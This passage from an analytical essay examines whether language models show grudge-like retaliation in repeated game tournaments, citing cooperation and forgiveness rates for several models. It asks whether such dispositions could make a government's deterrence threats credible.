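In a tournament where this probability was 10 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated again only 3.4 percent of the time after being exploited, compared with 15.5 percent for GPT-4o mini. In another tournament with the same probability but mostly language models as opponents, Gemini forgave 9.1 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3 percent and Claude 3 Haiku 62.6 percent. Gemini forgave less often than GPT-4o mini in both tournaments, but how often each model forgave depended heavily on its opponents.

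When a match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 2.2 percent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7 percent. In its reasoning, Gemini constantly mentioned how soon the match might end. This looks like calculation rather than a grudge, because Gemini defected from the start, before the other player could have wronged it.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models in a wider range of games. The table shows how often some of them cooperated after each kind of move by the opponent.

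| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and classes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 as strict reciprocators, a category meant for models that forgive a little more. But GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, so the labels don't fit the numbers well. The leading models also played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and it is sensible to refuse to cooperate with an opponent that always defects.

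Even consistent retaliation in these games would not show that a model has anything like anger, because defecting also earns more in that round. In the deterrence game, the defender loses by retaliating, so it needs a motive beyond its own payoff to do so. Researchers could test for that motive by having models play the deterrence game only once and in private. If a model retaliated, they could steer it away from anger and see whether it stopped retaliating.

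The last rounds of Affonso's games come closer to showing a motive of this kind, though it is a motive to cooperate. The players knew that the game would end after ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten, when the opponent could no longer punish defection. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in round ten, although it would have earned more by defecting. If Claude did so because of a settled disposition, that disposition would help make its promises credible, which is the second function Hirshleifer attributed to emotions. Affonso acknowledges that Claude may instead have failed to apply the reasoning that leads to defection in the last round.

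### Whether such a disposition could commit a model

For a tendency to retaliate to work as a commitment device, it has to be stable, costly to abandon and visible to opponents.

Models have recognizable styles. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) cites earlier research that found stable levels of cooperation and spite in chat models across repeated games. But the styles can change sharply from one version to the next, so an opponent who has learned how one version responds may misjudge its successor. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four leading models were more consistent, at between 69.0 and 71.5 percent.

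The government that owns the model can probably remove the disposition easily. A furious leader cannot decide to stop being furious, but an operator can rewrite the model's instructions, turn off the steering or switch to another model. After an attack, a government that would lose more by retaliating than by holding back has reason to do one of these things. The disposition commits the government to retaliate only if removing it would take too long or do the government more harm than retaliating. A system that retaliates within seconds might leave no time to intervene, but then its speed makes the threat credible, whether or not the system has anything like anger.

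A model could have an advantage over a person in how easily others can see how it will react. Observers in Tilburg's photograph experiment could hardly tell which strangers would refuse a low offer. A government with access to a rival's model could run it through the same crisis thousands of times, and in Payne's crisis tournament, opponents learned to predict GPT-5.2's restraint in far fewer encounters. Angry language alone would reveal much less, since a model can write it on request.

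As with readable programs, however, the rival may not use the copy it let others test. Suppose tests show that a model retaliates 90 percent of the time, but the challenger thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rival has replaced it with one that always gives in. The challenger then puts the chance of retaliation at 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. Deterring a challenger in the deterrence game takes 57 percent, so it attacks. If it put the chance of a replacement at 30 percent, it would put the chance of retaliation at 63 percent and hold back.

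A challenger with a faithful copy could also search for the largest attack the model tolerates, or for a way to make an attack look like an accident. People's anger is harder to exploit this way, because nobody can rehearse an attack on the same person a thousand times without that person finding out.
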